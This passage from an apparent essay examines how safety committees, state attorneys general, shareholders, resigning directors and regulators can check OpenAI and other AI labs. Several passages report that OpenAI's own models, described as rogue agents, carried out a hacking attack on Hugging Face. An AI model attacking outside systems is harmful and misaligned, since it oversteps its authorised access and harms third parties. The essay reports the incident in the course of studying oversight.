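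The council hadn't refused anything, so Google wasn't punishing it for dissent. But Google could end it with a short statement because its members had no fixed terms, no contract requiring Google to keep it, and no outside body to complain to. A safety committee that only advises management is in the same position, however distinguished its members.

### What the attorneys general can do

OpenAI's committee can complain to outside bodies. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that they would enforce this, according to MLex (2025). Under the October memorandum, senior managers of the for-profit company must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and more often if needed, in addition to the state's twice-yearly meetings with Foundation directors. OpenAI must agree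 an agenda with the state beforehand and provide "timely information about its operations".

OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before a change of control or mission, and a notice that omits material facts doesn't count as filed. California agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI had given it was accurate, and it reserved all its rights.

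Not For Private Gain reads the terms as letting the attorneys general intervene if the safety committee, for commercial reasons, fails to halt a dangerous release. If management ignored a refusal, the state could presumably also ask the San Francisco court named in the memorandum to enforce the committee's approval right. This may be the most useful part of the agreement for directors. But it would help only if someone told the state at once, so the committee's chair could agree in advance with the attorney general's office on whom to call.

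In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He then served a subpoena covering OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents and risks more broadly (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and the for-profit company. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

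OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, a year of access under the memorandum had not given the state what it needed.

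The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices. California could bring such claims against any company, with or without a charitable parent, so the special terms of 2025 probably remain untested in court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said in 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but there is no public sign that it has filed a similar suit.

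Bonta filed his suit about four months after the attack. If management is ignoring a committee's refusal, the committee can't wait that long and would need an emergency court order. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for such an order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A narrower request to enforce one recorded refusal would probably stand a better chance, since a judge wouldn't have to decide how dangerous the model was.

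### Who else can sue

Members of the public generally can't sue a board for neglecting its mission, though anyone injured by a model can sue over that injury. Attorneys general enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. At a public benefit corporation, Delaware law lets only shareholders sue directors for failing to weigh the public purpose properly. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

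At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake was worth $17 billion. Anthropic is now listed, so one rich investor could qualify to sue. But shareholders seldom want to complain that a company released a profitable product too soon. The OpenAI Foundation owns enough shares and has a reason to care, but nearly all its directors also sit on the board they would be suing.

Musk relied instead on having donated $38 million to OpenAI. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, immediately adopted it and dismissed his claims.

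Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two to sue for unjust enrichment. He sued in 2024, so the cut-off dates for his claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022. The jury found that any harm to him had come before those dates (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). Musk argued that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known long before.

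Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI, Musk's AI company, was also pursuing an appeal there in July, but in a separate case about trade secrets. The main consequence, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* correctly points out, is that after three weeks of trial the court had not decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity.

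Time limits on lawsuits are especially a problem when a board deliberates in secret. A donor may not hear of a broken promise for years, and the parties then argue in court about what he should have noticed. Musk also owned a competitor, so OpenAI could present his lawsuit as an attempt to sabotage a rival. An attorney general would not face that suspicion, but might be suspected of seeking publicity.

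### Resigning and speaking out

A director who has lost the argument can also resign, but that usually weakens the people who agree with them. If three members of a five-member committee favour a halt and one of them resigns, the vote is tied at two each and the halt fails. A former director loses the right to inspect company records, and the board may choose a more agreeable replacement.

Resigning makes more sense when a director has no prospect of winning and the public will learn the reason. Directors owe the company confidentiality, so they generally can't publish test results or repeat what colleagues said in a meeting. But a listed company that has to disclose a resignation over a disagreement must also publish any letter the director has sent it about the reasons. If the director disputes the company's account, the company must publish the director's reply too.

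A director of Anthropic or Meta could use such a letter to say that they wanted another month of testing, without revealing how anyone might misuse the model. The director should have their own lawyer check the letter. Kolter and Christiano couldn't rely on this rule, because they are directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and nonprofits don't make these filings.

Confidentiality generally doesn't stop a director from reporting suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has asked anyone with information about incidents like the Hugging Face attack to contact his office. The state's protections for AI whistleblowers cover employees, so an outside director would have less protection. But outside directors don't depend on the company for their main income. They should report to the state before resigning, while they can still get the documents that officials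 will ask about.

Directors who stay rarely criticise the company in public. Kolter told the jury in *Musk v. Altman*, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He testified two months before the Hugging Face attack and may have accurately described what he had seen. Praise from a respected safety researcher is valuable to OpenAI, so Kolter has some influence because he could stop offering it.

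A committee could use this influence by publishing one sentence each year confirming that it received the information it asked for and that management carried out its decisions. If the sentence were missing one year, outsiders would know to ask why, and no director would have revealed a secret. Management might press members to sign the statement even if it were untrue, so each member should sign separately.

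### Boards or regulators

Toner and McCauley concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that companies shouldn't make these decisions alone. In May 2024 they wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called on governments to regulate. McCauley's trial testimony that the board depended on the leadership for information supports this conclusion, since a regulator with a legal right to documents depends less on the leadership's goodwill. California's complaint about the subpoenas shows that a regulator still depends on that goodwill somewhat.

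Most of the pressures that can defeat a board have little effect on a regulator. Employees can't overturn its decision by resigning, investors can't cut off its computing power, and a founder can't vote it out. A regulator can also hold every company in the country to the same rule, so blocking one model doesn't simply send customers to a domestic competitor. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the plane within days, and the American ban lasted 20 months, longer than Boeing's directors probably would have kept the plane grounded themselves.

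The usual reply is that companies know more and act faster. The US aviation regulator approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding its MCAS software, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator. State officials also had little information at first after the Hugging Face attack. A coalition of states sent OpenAI a letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) released on 4 August, that drew on Hugging Face's interim technical report and on articles from Reuters and Tom's Hardware.

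OpenAI, by contrast, began pausing internal work on Astra within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. But staff and management started the pause, so the example supports letting them pause a model at once, not leaving the final decision to part-time directors. Companies don't always know more, either. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

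Regulators also come under political pressure. President Trump opposes slowing AI development and in 2025 signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). A regulator whose head the president can fire at will might approve a model that a committee whose members serve fixed terms would refuse.

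The law could also make a board's refusal binding. A legislature could forbid companies from releasing a frontier model over their safety committee's recorded objection, and require the committee to send each refusal to a regulator within a day. Officials could enforce this without judging whether the model is safe, because they would need only to compare the committee's decision with what the company released. An engineer whose boss told her to launch anyway would have a legal reason to refuse.

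Such a law might make directors more reluctant to refuse, since every refusal would reach the government, and it would give management another reason to want compliant directors. It would also do nothing about a dangerous model that the committee had approved. A regulator would need its own technical staff to catch such a model, and the power to refuse it.
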